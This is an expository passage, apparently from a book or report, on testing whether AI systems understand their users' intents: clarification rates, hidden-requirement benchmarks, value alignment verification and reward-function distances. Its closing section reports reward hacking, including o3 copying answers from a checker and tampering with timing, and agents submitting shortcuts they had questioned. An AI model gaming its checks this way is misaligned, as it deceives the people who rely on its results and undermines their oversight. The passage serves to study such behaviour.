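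In the emotional-support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3.1 percent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. People asked follow-up questions in 27.9 percent of their messages and gave acknowledgements in 12.9 percent, compared with 10.8 and 1.1 percent for the model. Across all three collections, the model's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. Training on people's preferences between answers made the gap worse.

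A prompt designed to close the gap led the model to ask follow-up questions in 42 percent of messages, well above the human rate. But its few clarifying questions matched the human supporters' no more often than chance would predict. *Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models talk with a simulated partner who was vague, indirect or too upset to explain. Telling the models to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase was also largely ineffective.

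*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares logs of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models, drawn from WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant. The models asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns, while users asked the models to clarify in 6 percent of theirs. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, compared with 1.7 times as many when the assistant was human.

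The paper's headline finding, that models clarify three times less often than humans, compares the models with their users. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in just 2 percent of their turns. A low rate of questions is not a defect in an assistant that usually gets the request right, and these people seem to have needed clarification less than the models did. Their users corrected a misunderstanding or rephrased a request in about 7 percent of turns, compared with about 23 percent for users of the models. Part of this difference may come from easier requests in MultiWOZ, since the tasks differed between the collections.

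The models often gave long answers instead of asking. They supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. An answer that covers several readings may contain what the user wanted, but it doesn't show which reading the model thought was right. Covering several readings also fails when the task is an action, since an assistant can't both delete a message and keep it.

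Misunderstandings tended to persist. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12 percent at the start and rose to 30 percent after one such message. More than a tenth of sessions were restarts, in which the user had abandoned an earlier attempt within the past half hour.

The models in these logs acknowledged requests more often than the people did, the reverse of the 2023 result. The two studies used different models and counted acknowledgements differently. In 2023, acknowledging had to be the sole purpose of a message. In 2025, it was enough for the model to repeat part of the request, as in "I can help you write a story". Shaikh and colleagues warn that frequent acknowledgements give users a false sense of being understood. A person's "I see" carries some information because people tend to hesitate or look puzzled when they don't see. A user learns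 little from an acknowledgement when the model acknowledges nearly every request, just as they learn little from a paraphrase when the model paraphrases everything.

### A test with hidden requirements

Counting a system's questions doesn't show whether they help. To measure that, a researcher has to know what the user wanted and what the request left out. Zhang and colleagues built Drift-Bench++ for this purpose, using tasks from WebShop, a shopping test, and from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

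They first broke each task into separate requirements. In one task, a shopper wants black wide-leg jeans with a regular fit and tummy control, in size 3X-Large, for less than $20. A language model then rewrote each request to include one of eleven kinds of fault, such as a missing detail, a false assumption or an ambiguous word. In the jeans request, it replaced the price limit with a remark about the shopper's budget.

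Each faulty request had to pass three checks. Two language models from different families had to agree on what had changed. A program confirmed that the hidden value no longer appeared in the text. The researchers then ran both versions of the task to see whether the fault affected the result. In the jeans example, 14 products met the shopper's real requirements, while 25 met the faulty request. The checks rejected 31 percent of the shopping requests and nearly half of the others, leaving 1,780 shopping, 555 retail and 208 airline tasks.

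The simulated user has limited patience, which starts at 10 points in the standard setting. Each question reduces it by 2 points and each rejected proposal by 4, while searching the shop doesn't reduce it. When too few points remain for the agent to talk to the user, it has to submit its best guess. The user may also change their mind without saying so, for example by adding, dropping or replacing a requirement. The agent then has to notice that something it learned earlier is out of date.

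The table gives success in percent, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model. For shopping, success is an average score that includes partial credit, and for the other tasks it is the share completed correctly.

| Tasks | No questions | Plain asking | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 52.5 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Retail service | 49.9 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| Airline service | 46.6 | 55.3 | 59.5 |

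The best method on the shopping tasks was an agent that Zhang and colleagues assembled for comparison. It keeps a list of the user's requirements, checks each proposal against the list before submitting it, and notes which questions were useful in earlier tasks. BED-LLM scored 56.0 percent on the shopping tasks, the highest of the previously published methods.

Questions helped much more in retail service than in shopping. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater consequences of a mistake when the agent changes a customer's records. The scoring probably contributes too, because a shopping agent may earn partial credit even if it misses one requirement, and several products may be acceptable. Asking also helped more when requests were worse. With four faults in each airline request, success fell to 6.8 percent without questions but only to 46.5 percent with plain asking.

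### Succeeding without finding out

Zhang and colleagues divided successes by what the agent knew when it submitted its answer. A success was *earned* if the agent had found out every hidden requirement and *inferred* if it had not. For plain asking on the shopping tasks, the earned success rate was 19.2 percent and the inferred rate was 31.4 percent. (These add up to less than the overall success rate of 54.8 percent because they leave out tasks with nothing hidden at the end.) The agent therefore achieved more than half of its successes without fully knowing what the user wanted.

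An agent gets "earned" credit for requirements it asks about, but also for those that the user volunteers, that come up when the user rejects a proposal, or that the agent discovers while searching. In retail service, agents that could not ask questions still had earned success of 27.6 percent.

In retail service, agents using plain asking found out all the hidden requirements in 42.2 percent of tasks. Dividing the published success figure for each group of tasks by that group's share of all tasks gives a success rate of 74 percent when the agent had found out everything and 56 percent when it hadn't. A correct result was therefore about 1.3 times as likely when the agent knew all the requirements. On the shopping tasks, the average score was 0.57 with full knowledge and 0.47 without, so a customer who judges only by the result can barely tell whether the agent had full knowledge.

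When a system correctly infers what a user wants without asking, its success may sometimes reflect real understanding. A good shop assistant can guess from experience what a customer wants, and would often guess right about other customers too. Other successes are luck, or occur because the user wanted the usual thing. Tasks with unusual hidden requirements would help to distinguish these from real understanding.

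The results also show that a system can ask about the right thing without finding it out. With plain asking on the shopping tasks, only 36 percent of questions were about a requirement that was hidden and still unknown. For GPT-5.5 the share was 69 percent, and the more elaborate method raised it to 76 percent. But with that method, GPT-5.5 found out everything in only 13.2 percent of tasks, down from 19.5 percent, and its success fell too. A perceptive question shows the principal that the system noticed something it didn't know, but she still has to check that it found the answer.

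### When the question changes the answer

In Drift-Bench++, a question can prompt the user to reconsider. If the agent asks the jeans shopper about colour, the shopper may decide on grey. Zhang and colleagues set the chance of this at 20 percent for users they call rational and 80 percent for those they call dependent. A change prompted by a question uses up one of the changes already possible in the task, so agents that ask more questions do not face more changes in total. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but in real life, people might well change their minds more when asked more questions.

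Changes of mind account for most of the benefit of asking on the shopping tasks. Without them, success was 61.6 percent with no questions and 62.5 percent with plain asking, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In retail service, asking still raised success by more than 13 points without changes of mind. When changes were included, many retail failures came from agents pursuing a goal they had learned but the user had since changed. In 72 percent of the failures that Zhang and colleagues could check after a change of mind, plain-asking agents had submitted something that would have satisfied the user's previous intent.

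Such changes make an answer harder to score because the assistant may get credit for discovering a wish that its own question helped to create, as with the newsletters from the woman's half-abandoned hobby. If she wrote down her answers beforehand, the tester can see which ones changed. The wording of the question also matters, since "I'll delete the newsletters, all right?" invites agreement more than "What should I do with the newsletters?"

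### Hidden goals in planning tasks

In another experiment, asking questions made some models worse. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) used five standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries. In each task, a robot knows only some of a person's goals, and the person has mistaken beliefs about the robot's situation. A language model is given the robot's goals, the robot's and the person's views of the situation, and the plan the person expects the robot to follow. It must then name all of the person's goals and no others.

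None of the models asked a question unless told to. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because the prompts asked directly for the list of goals, and nobody was there to answer a question. The researchers then had the models write questions, which another model, DeepSeek, answered with full knowledge of the goals.

Gemma, a model from Google, completely solved 42 percent of block-stacking problems, up from 13 percent. Its results on the other four kinds of problem changed little. Qwen, which had been the stronger model, improved from 19 to 27 percent on block stacking but did worse on the other four kinds, falling from 52 to 37 percent on planetary rover problems.

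After asking questions, the models more often attributed goals to the person that the person didn't have. Qwen did this in 11 percent of its answers before asking and 36 percent after, while Gemma went from 17 to 33 percent. Perhaps mentioning a possible goal in a question made a model more likely to include it. In the mailbox example, an assistant that asks about tax records, warranties and concert programmes might keep all three even though the woman wanted only the first two.

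The answers were often flawed. DeepSeek sometimes listed every goal, which left nothing to infer, and at other times it gave false information, such as saying that the robot's list was already complete. If a system does poorly after asking a question, the cause may therefore be a bad question, a bad answer or a failure to use a good answer.

### Simulated and real users

Most of this evidence depends on simulated users, because real people are expensive and can't repeat the same conversation with a dozen agents. Drift-Bench++ reduces the risk of unreliable answers from the simulated user by using an ordinary program to set what the user wants and how much the user reveals. A language model only matches the agent's question to a requirement and puts the answer into words.

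The simulated user's character still affects the results as much as the agent's ability does. In retail service, the same plain-asking agent had a success rate of 77 percent with the dependent user, who is more patient and reveals more at a time, and 41 percent with an avoidant one, who refuses half of the questions the first time. Other language models could usually tell the five characters apart by their messages, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that real users come in these types or proportions.

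Pranav M R and colleagues offer evidence that a model trained to question simulated users can also ask real people better questions. They removed some of the details from descriptions of images and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, question a simulated user who knew the full description. Training rewarded the model for the share of missing details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, and with fewer questions. The people in the study knew exactly which image they wanted, so the result is weaker evidence about cases like the newsletters, where the user hasn't decided what they want.

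Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 real sessions from ten weeks of use of an unnamed commercial AI agent. They included only sessions with at least two user messages. Two language models judged whether the later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions where the two judges strictly agreed, 23.7 percent showed some misalignment between the request and what the user wanted. These sessions needed more steps and received lower quality scores.

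This figure counts flawed or changed requests, including ones that the agent may have handled well. It also misses misunderstandings that the user never noticed or mentioned, so it doesn't measure how often the agent misunderstood. The company does not release the data, so nobody else can check the judgements. The sessions do show that people using agents for real work often have to correct or change what they first asked for.

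### When a system asks nothing

If the woman's assistant starts work without asking a question, it may have good reason to be confident. For instance, it may have searched the mailbox and found the warranty. It may also be confident and wrong, or it may not have noticed that anything was unclear. Or it may have noticed and decided that the matter wasn't worth interrupting her for.

An assistant's silence is usually weak evidence of whether it has understood. In the example at the start of this section, 70 percent of the assistants that had understood said nothing about warranties, as did 95 percent of those that hadn't, so silence has a weight of 0.74 and counts slightly against understanding. Silence is even weaker evidence when an assistant hardly ever asks questions. The models in the 2025 logs asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns. By Bayes's theorem, learning that such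 a model didn't ask in a given turn can multiply the probability that it has understood by at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

A tester can find out what silence means for a particular assistant by giving the same request to fresh copies, some with the key information and some without. Suppose that copies ask whether to delete or archive 60 percent of the time when they haven't been told that the account is nearly full, and 5 percent of the time when they have. Silence is then about 2.4 times as likely (0.95/0.40) from a copy that has the information as from one that lacks it. If copies ask equally often in both cases, they are asking out of habit, and their silence is no evidence that they have the information. The test has to be repeated for other missing information, since an assistant that reliably asks about storage may never ask about letters. The test also requires that the assistant be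 able to ask. When it works overnight while the woman is asleep, she can judge it only by what it does.

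## Evidence from choices in test situations

A principal can't correct an AI system while she sleeps, but she can test it beforehand. Suppose she is moving house and the system will plan the packing. Hurried packing saves time but breaks things, and she accepts one broken item only if hurrying saves more than 4 hours. To find out whether the system has understood this, a tester can offer it pairs of plans and see which it chooses for her.

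In one pair, the hurried plan breaks an item and saves 3 hours, so she would want the careful plan. In another, it saves 5 hours, so she would want the hurried one. A system that chooses correctly both times values an unbroken item at between 3 and 5 hours, but its value may still be wrong. If it is 3.3 hours, for example, the system will break an item to save 3.5 hours, which she would not accept. Testing the system on pairs at 3.9 and 4.1 hours would reveal this mistake, and a system that chooses correctly on both values the item at between 3.9 and 4.1 hours.

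Passing the narrower test is also stronger evidence. Suppose a system that has not understood her is equally likely to have any figure from 0 to 10 hours. It passes the test at 3 and 5 hours with probability 0.2, and the test at 3.9 and 4.1 hours with probability 0.02. If a system that has understood her always passes, a pass has a weight of 5 on the wide test and 50 on the narrow one.

Neither test shows whether the system has understood that the woman doesn't want strangers reading her papers, because every plan so far treats her papers the same way. A system that gives no weight to her privacy therefore makes all the choices she would make, however many questions the tester asks about hours and breakages. To detect such a system, the tester needs a pair of plans that treat her papers differently, for example a pair in which the movers in one plan save 2 hours by sorting through her desk.

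### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out a general method for building such tests. They compare the result to a driving test, a short set of questions that any system can take. They describe what a person wants by a reward function that adds up the features of an outcome, each multiplied by a weight:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

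For the woman, the features are hours, breakages and intrusions on her privacy. The weights could be −1, −4 and −20, since she dislikes all three. If Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the total features of plans A and B, a system with weights w′ prefers A when

w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A preference between two plans cuts this space in two and excludes all the weights on one side, leaving a *half-space*. In the 3-hour pair, the careful plan takes 3 hours more and breaks one item fewer, so the difference is (3, −1, 0). Choosing the careful plan excludes all weights under which avoiding a breakage is worth less than 3 hours. The third entry is zero because the plans don't differ on privacy, so the choice doesn't restrict the privacy weight.

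Each further question rules out more weights, until only those that lead to acceptable choices remain. Some questions become redundant. For example, if a system's choices follow from fixed weights, a system that refuses a breakage for 3.9 hours must also refuse one for 3 hours. Brown and colleagues remove redundant questions to keep the test short.

They call a system's policy π′ *ε-value aligned* in an environment if, in every state s,

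V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

Here V\*(s) is the most the person could expect to get from state s onwards, and V^π′(s) is what they can expect if the system acts for them. The person's reward function determines both values, and ε is the largest loss they will tolerate. The test designer also sets how often a misaligned system may pass and how often an aligned one may fail. These error rates resemble the guess rate and the slip rate, but the definition of value alignment concerns what the system does, so it combines understanding with compliance. A system that knows the woman's figure of 4 hours but hurries anyway is not value aligned.

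The tolerance matters for narrow tests. A system with a figure of 4.2 hours fails the question at 4.1 hours, although the mistake leaves the woman worse off by the equivalent of only 0.1 hours. Brown and colleagues therefore drop questions from approximate tests when the two options differ by less than ε.

They prove that a tester can verify exact alignment, with ε = 0, if the system always does what is best under some reward function and uses the same features as the person. Any of four kinds of question will do:

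- *Weights.* The system reports its weights, which takes one question.
- *Rewards.* The system scores individual states. With k features, k well-chosen states are enough.
- *Long-run values.* The system reports how good each state and action is in the long run, and the tester calculates the rewards from that.
- *Preferences.* The system chooses between two courses of action.

Asking a system only what it would do in a given state can't establish exact alignment. A system that acts at random could give the right answer every time by chance, so no finite number of these questions can rule out such a system. For a language model, the most practical questions are about which option it prefers, because it can make a choice but has no list of reward weights to report.

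In one experiment, a robot had to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. Two questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions: whether it preferred a short route to a long one, and whether it preferred a detour on land to a route through water. On many randomly generated grids, tests based on weights or preferences made no mistakes, while tests based on single actions sometimes passed a misaligned agent.

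A driving simulation was closer to real use, because the method had to learn the person's values from their answers. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every system correctly. One of these tests used only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated person had answered. When the researchers supplied their own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72 percent. They had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned systems, so guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time. If the test misclassified aligned and misaligned systems at the same rate, an aligned system was about 2.6 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one.

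Even the 72 percent figure is uncertain. To decide which systems were aligned, the researchers judged whether a drive produced by each reward function looked reasonable. They admit that this procedure is unjustified, since it doesn't examine situations that a reasonable driver seldom reaches. The pilot suggests that getting reliable answers from people may be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics of the test.

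Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the system share the same features. But they point out that a system can learn complex features, and that other researchers have built robots that detect when known features can't explain a person's behaviour and ask about the missing ones. Such a robot would have no reason to ask the woman about privacy, because her answers so far haven't depended on it and can all be explained by hours and breakages.

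They also prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify a system for every environment with the same states and rewards. In both, the system can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the person values a state at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system should stay in the environment where the chance of reaching the best state is slightly below 0.6, and gamble in the one where it is slightly above. This applies the test at 3.9 and 4.1 hours to every state at once. Verification still takes many choices, because the system must choose in nearly every state of each environment. With a thousand states, it makes about 2,000 choices, and the tester must already know how much the person values each state.

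### Different rewards that lead to the same choices

Developers sometimes train a separate model, called a reward model, to score outcomes. A tester can then compare its scores directly with the person's, instead of inferring the system's preferences from its choices. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give a reason to do so in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose the woman would rather move on Saturday than on Sunday, and on Sunday than on Monday, but the system ranks Monday above Sunday. As long as Saturday is available, the system picks the right day. If the van is booked on Saturday, it picks Monday, the day she likes least.

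Comparing reward values directly can also mislead, because different reward functions can lead to the same choices. Changing the units doesn't affect a system's choices, and neither does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor. For example, the planner could earn 5 points when the van is loaded and lose them when it is unloaded. Without discounting, repeated loading and unloading earns nothing. In general, the added terms cancel in the long run, leaving an amount that depends only on the starting state. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) therefore treats reward functions that differ only by shaping as equivalent. Differences in units and shaping are harmless, though they are part of the reason a unique objective can't be recovered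 from behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of difference. It removes any shaping, computes the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a chosen range of situations, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. If the woman scores Saturday, Sunday and Monday as 3, 2 and 1, and the system scores them as 3, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0.5. If there is no shaping to remove, the distance is also 0.5, even though both score Saturday highest.

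A small distance limits how much the person can lose. If the system does what is best under its own reward function, the loss by the person's reward function R is at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the person's rewards. K is large when the comparison rarely included situations that the system will encounter, so a small distance measured on ordinary moves guarantees little about unusual ones. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 it equals 1,600 × K‖R‖₂D, so it is informative only when D is tiny.

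In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A small STARC distance limits the worst possible loss, and a large one shows that a large loss is possible. They argue that EPIC provides neither guarantee when one compares all policies instead of only the best ones. But a STARC distance applies to one environment, and the tester has to know how actions change that environment, which EPIC doesn't require. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference.

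*Dynamics-aware* distances are meant to address another weakness of EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions in situations outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. But a tester may still need to examine those situations, because a misunderstanding is most likely to matter there.

Computing any of these distances requires the person's reward function, which Gleave and colleagues accept is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways and trusting the largest group that agrees, though the whole group could be wrong in the same way. The woman can't write down her reward function, but she and the system could each score the same fifty plans. The correlation between their scores would show how closely they agree on those plans, even if she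 gives higher scores overall.

### Serving the outcome behind an instruction

In the tests described so far, the tester chose the options, which showed the system what was at stake. In ordinary work, a system has to notice for itself that something could break or that privacy could be at risk. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured whether AI agents do this in software and research projects in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (October 2026). In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most payments that timed out had already gone through, so an agent that simply adds retries will charge customers twice.

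The TiGanEval benchmark contains 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a program can check, and an agent can discover all of them by reading the project's files or running experiments. The owner's instruction covers at most two of the five, and in 39 percent of the tasks it covers none. The owner may also be wrong about the cause of the problem. Claude Opus 5 drafted the tasks, and human experts then checked that the evidence in each project supported only one required behaviour.

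Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the *literal* condition, agents received an incomplete instruction and were told to do only what the owner asked. In the *partial* condition, they received the same instruction but were told to treat it as evidence and find out what the project needed. In the *full* condition, the instruction listed all five requirements. If a delivery failed in either of the first two conditions, a simulated owner described one problem that had appeared in use, such as a customer being charged twice, and the agent could try again, up to a total of four deliveries.

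The researchers tested twelve models, eight of which they class as frontier models. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each of the eight met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, 1st delivery | Partial, 1st delivery | Partial, by 4th delivery | Full, 1st delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
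| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

First-delivery success was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with an incomplete instruction than with a complete one. Success required meeting all five requirements, so an agent that met each one independently 90 percent of the time would succeed in 59 percent of tasks. The average share of requirements met fell less, by 23 to 43 points. The agents inferred some of what was missing, since the share they met was 16 to 34 points higher in the partial condition than in the literal one.

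The full condition measures how often a model fails at the work itself, which many tests of understanding leave out, so the weight of a success can be roughly estimated. Agents in the literal condition had not looked for unstated requirements, so their success rate serves as a guess rate. Agents in the full condition knew everything they needed, so their failure rate serves as a slip rate. For GPT-5.6-Sol, meeting all five requirements at the first delivery then has a weight of about 20 (64.1/3.1), though this estimate is based on only two successes in the literal condition. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weight is about 4. A failure by GPT-5.6-Sol has a weight of 0.37, which is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model fails over a third of the tasks even with complete instructions.

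The agents did worse in research than in software. In the partial condition, the frontier models' first deliveries met 56 to 81 percent as many software requirements as in the full condition, but only 30 to 66 percent as many research requirements. Liu and colleagues explain that a missed software requirement tends to produce a visible error when the agent runs the program. Missing a research requirement, such as a control or a limit on a range, causes no error, so the agent has to find the requirement in the records. Packing plans resemble research because a plan that ignores the woman's privacy also causes no error.

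The owner's complaints helped only partly. After a problem was reported, agents met 37 to 59 percent of the underlying requirements in the next delivery, but they met at most 18 percent of the remaining requirements before anyone reported them. In one task, the owner reported that a program had failed to close a connection when a data stream ended. The actual requirement was to close it exactly once, whether the stream ended, failed or was abandoned halfway. Some agents fixed the reported case and tested only that one.

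Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failures in the partial condition. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a check that printed the violation, then did nothing about it. In another 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. Twenty-four were breakdowns such as endless loops, which provide little evidence about understanding. Writing a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way. The plans often left out the same requirements that the agents missed without one.

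The benchmark measures whether an agent finds what a project needs, which usually but not always matches what its owner intends. A shop owner who asks for payment retries surely doesn't want to charge customers twice, even if this never occurred to her. But an owner who only wants a quick demonstration might turn down some of the other requirements. No real owners took part in the benchmark. Instructions do often seem to leave out requirements. In 100 real conversations between programmers and AI agents, the researchers judged that 56 percent of the initial instructions left out something the task turned out to require. They also judged that an agent could have inferred 52 percent of the useful later requirements from what had come before, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

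### Predicting the principal's verdict

A system that makes a bad choice may have misunderstood what its principal wants, or it may have a different aim. A tester can distinguish these by asking "Which plan would she choose?" instead of "Which plan do you choose?" Brown and colleagues' preference questions can be reworded this way without other changes. A system that answers correctly knows how the woman weighs hours against breakages, even if it doesn't act on that knowledge.

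One way to test whether a system has understood its principal is to have it predict which finished plans she would accept. She reviews a set of new plans and privately records her verdicts, which the system then tries to predict. If she accepts 80 percent of the plans, a system that always predicts acceptance will be right 80 percent of the time, so a high score alone is weak evidence of understanding. It is better to compare the system's score with that of a fresh copy that has not received her instructions. If the copy predicts 75 percent of her verdicts correctly and the instructed system predicts 90 percent, the instructions have removed 60 percent of the errors.

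The system can also estimate the probability that the tester will accept each plan. She scores each estimate by its squared error, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 0.9 scores 0.01 if she accepts the plan and 0.81 if she rejects it. If she accepts 80 percent of the plans, always answering 0.8 gives an average score of 0.16. A system that scores lower than this can tell to some extent which plans she will reject. Probabilities near 0.5 show where it is unsure, and she can then tell it more about those cases.

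Her inconsistency limits how well any system can predict her verdicts. Suppose she judges the same plans again a month later and agrees with herself 90 percent of the time. If her lapses are independent and equally likely for every plan, each verdict matches her settled view about 95 percent of the time. A perfect model of that view would score about 95 percent, and its errors would come from her lapses rather than from misunderstanding her.

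The tester also has to decide which verdict the system should predict. The shop owner might approve the retry module on delivery and be furious about double charges a week later. A system that correctly predicts her approval may not know about the double charges. Asking the system to predict what her verdict will be after a month of use is a better test of whether it understands her purpose, but the tester must wait a month to check the answer or show her the consequences in advance.

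Testing predictions and choices on the same cases is useful. If the system predicts that its principal would reject a plan and then chooses it for her, explaining her wishes further will not solve the problem. If it makes the right choice but predicts that she would have made the other one, the match was probably a coincidence, like three of the matches in Shattuck's study of army officers.

### How many cases a test needs

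Brown and colleagues needed only six questions for one of their perfect tests because they assumed that a system's choices follow from fixed weights on known features. Under this assumption, each answer also gives information about how the system would choose in many other cases. Without it, each answer shows only how the system handled one case, so the tester needs many more questions.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, calculated how many. They define a subject by a set of questions and the probability that each question comes up, and score every answer from 0 to 1. An agent understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a "ridiculous" answer, which scores 0. An agent may therefore be wrong fairly often, and "I don't know" can earn a good score where it is reasonable. This definition suits intents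 well, because the woman can forgive an assistant that keeps a few useless receipts but not one that deletes her father's letters.

Nobody can ask every question, so the tester draws some at random. Suppose a system fails with probability r on each case. The chance that it passes n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 5 percent, it passes 60 cases in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. Sixty passes without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. For n passes without a failure, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's formula reduces to

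r ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. The table gives the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence.

| Cases | No failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 68% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.09% |

A bound of 5 percent is often too weak for serious mistakes. To have a 95 percent chance of getting through 100 uses without a ridiculous answer, a system can give one in at most about 0.05 percent of uses. Showing this takes nearly 6,000 cases with no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that people charge between $5 and $50 to judge an answer, so a test of 10,000 cases would cost $100,000 at $10 each. A program can check some answers for less, but the woman has to judge packing plans herself.

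Explanations can reduce the number of test questions needed, under strict conditions. If a system reveals the procedure it uses for half of all cases, and that procedure is correct, the tester can use every question on the other half. Each of those questions then replaces two to four ordinary ones. Leyton-Brown and Shoham assume that the system really uses the procedure and applies it reliably, an assumption they call optimistic. They mean an exact procedure, such as program code or a lookup in a known table. If the packing system runs a line of code that accepts a breakage only above 4 hours, the tester can read it and move on to privacy. A language model's explanation in words doesn't justify the same reduction, since models often explain a rule correctly and then fail to apply it.

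Testing many versions of a system can also make the bound unreliable. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions, each with a true failure rate of 5 percent, and keeps any version that passes all 60 test cases. The chance that at least one version passes by luck is about 61 percent. The developer should test the chosen version again on new cases.

The bound applies only to situations drawn from the same source as the test cases. If all sixty come from ordinary moves between flats, it does not cover a move that involves a piano or a house full of confidential files. Even within one source, failures can be rare but include the ones that matter most, such as losing the fifty tax records and letters among the woman's 40,000 messages.

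A tester can draw separate samples from the areas where mistakes would do the most harm. With four such areas, sixty passes in each give a 5 percent bound per area, but the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 20 percent. To have 95 percent confidence in all four bounds at once, the tester needs 86 passes in each area, or 344 in total. The tester still has to choose the areas, and if nobody thinks of privacy, none of the 344 cases will test it.

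## When a system shows that it understood and acts otherwise

A system that knows what its principal wants can still do something else. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described many such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way that the person who set the task did not want.

In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make some code run as fast as possible. A program checked the code's output and measured its speed. o3 instead wrote code that took the correct answer from the checking program and interfered with the timing. METR found reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs (30.4 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On HCAST, a larger set made up mostly of software tasks, it found only 8 cases in 1,087 runs (0.7 percent). METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could see the whole scoring program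 in RE-Bench.

When METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time. Telling it beforehand to solve the task in the intended way made little difference to how it behaved. METR contrasts this with an older system that learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game. That system had no concept of what people mean by a race, so it could not have known it was doing anything wrong.

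The ten answers are good evidence that o3 could recognise the user's intent, but o3 gave them after it had acted. Once somebody asked, GPT-4o also recognised that the word it had just put in the poem didn't rhyme. The question may also have prompted the answer, since people seldom ask whether something matched their intentions unless they suspect that it didn't. A tester can check for this by asking the same question after honest solutions and seeing whether the model still answers no.

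### What agents write when they take a shortcut

What an agent writes while working can show whether it knew about the problem before anyone asked. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 reward hacked in 51 percent of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71 percent, and changing the software they worked through had no clear effect. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified what the agents had written in 681 runs that two judges had both labeled as reward hacking.

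In 404 of these runs (59.3 percent), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. This figure overstates how often agents knew they were going against the task-setter's wishes, because in 291 of the 404 the agent presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. It knew what it was doing but may have thought the shortcut was allowed. The other 113 runs, about 17 percent of the total, are better evidence that the agent knew it was going against those wishes, because it questioned the method and submitted the result anyway.

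*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that models that break the rules of games do so deliberately. It compares them with a child playing Tower of Hanoi, who may put a large disc on a smaller one by accident even after hearing the rules. The models sometimes stated the rules and dismissed the legitimate alternatives before cheating, which is strong evidence that they knew the rules. A model that had cheated once also almost always did so again. This repetition shows that the cheating is not accidental, but it could still come from a misunderstanding, since a child who had learned the rule the wrong way round would also break it every time.

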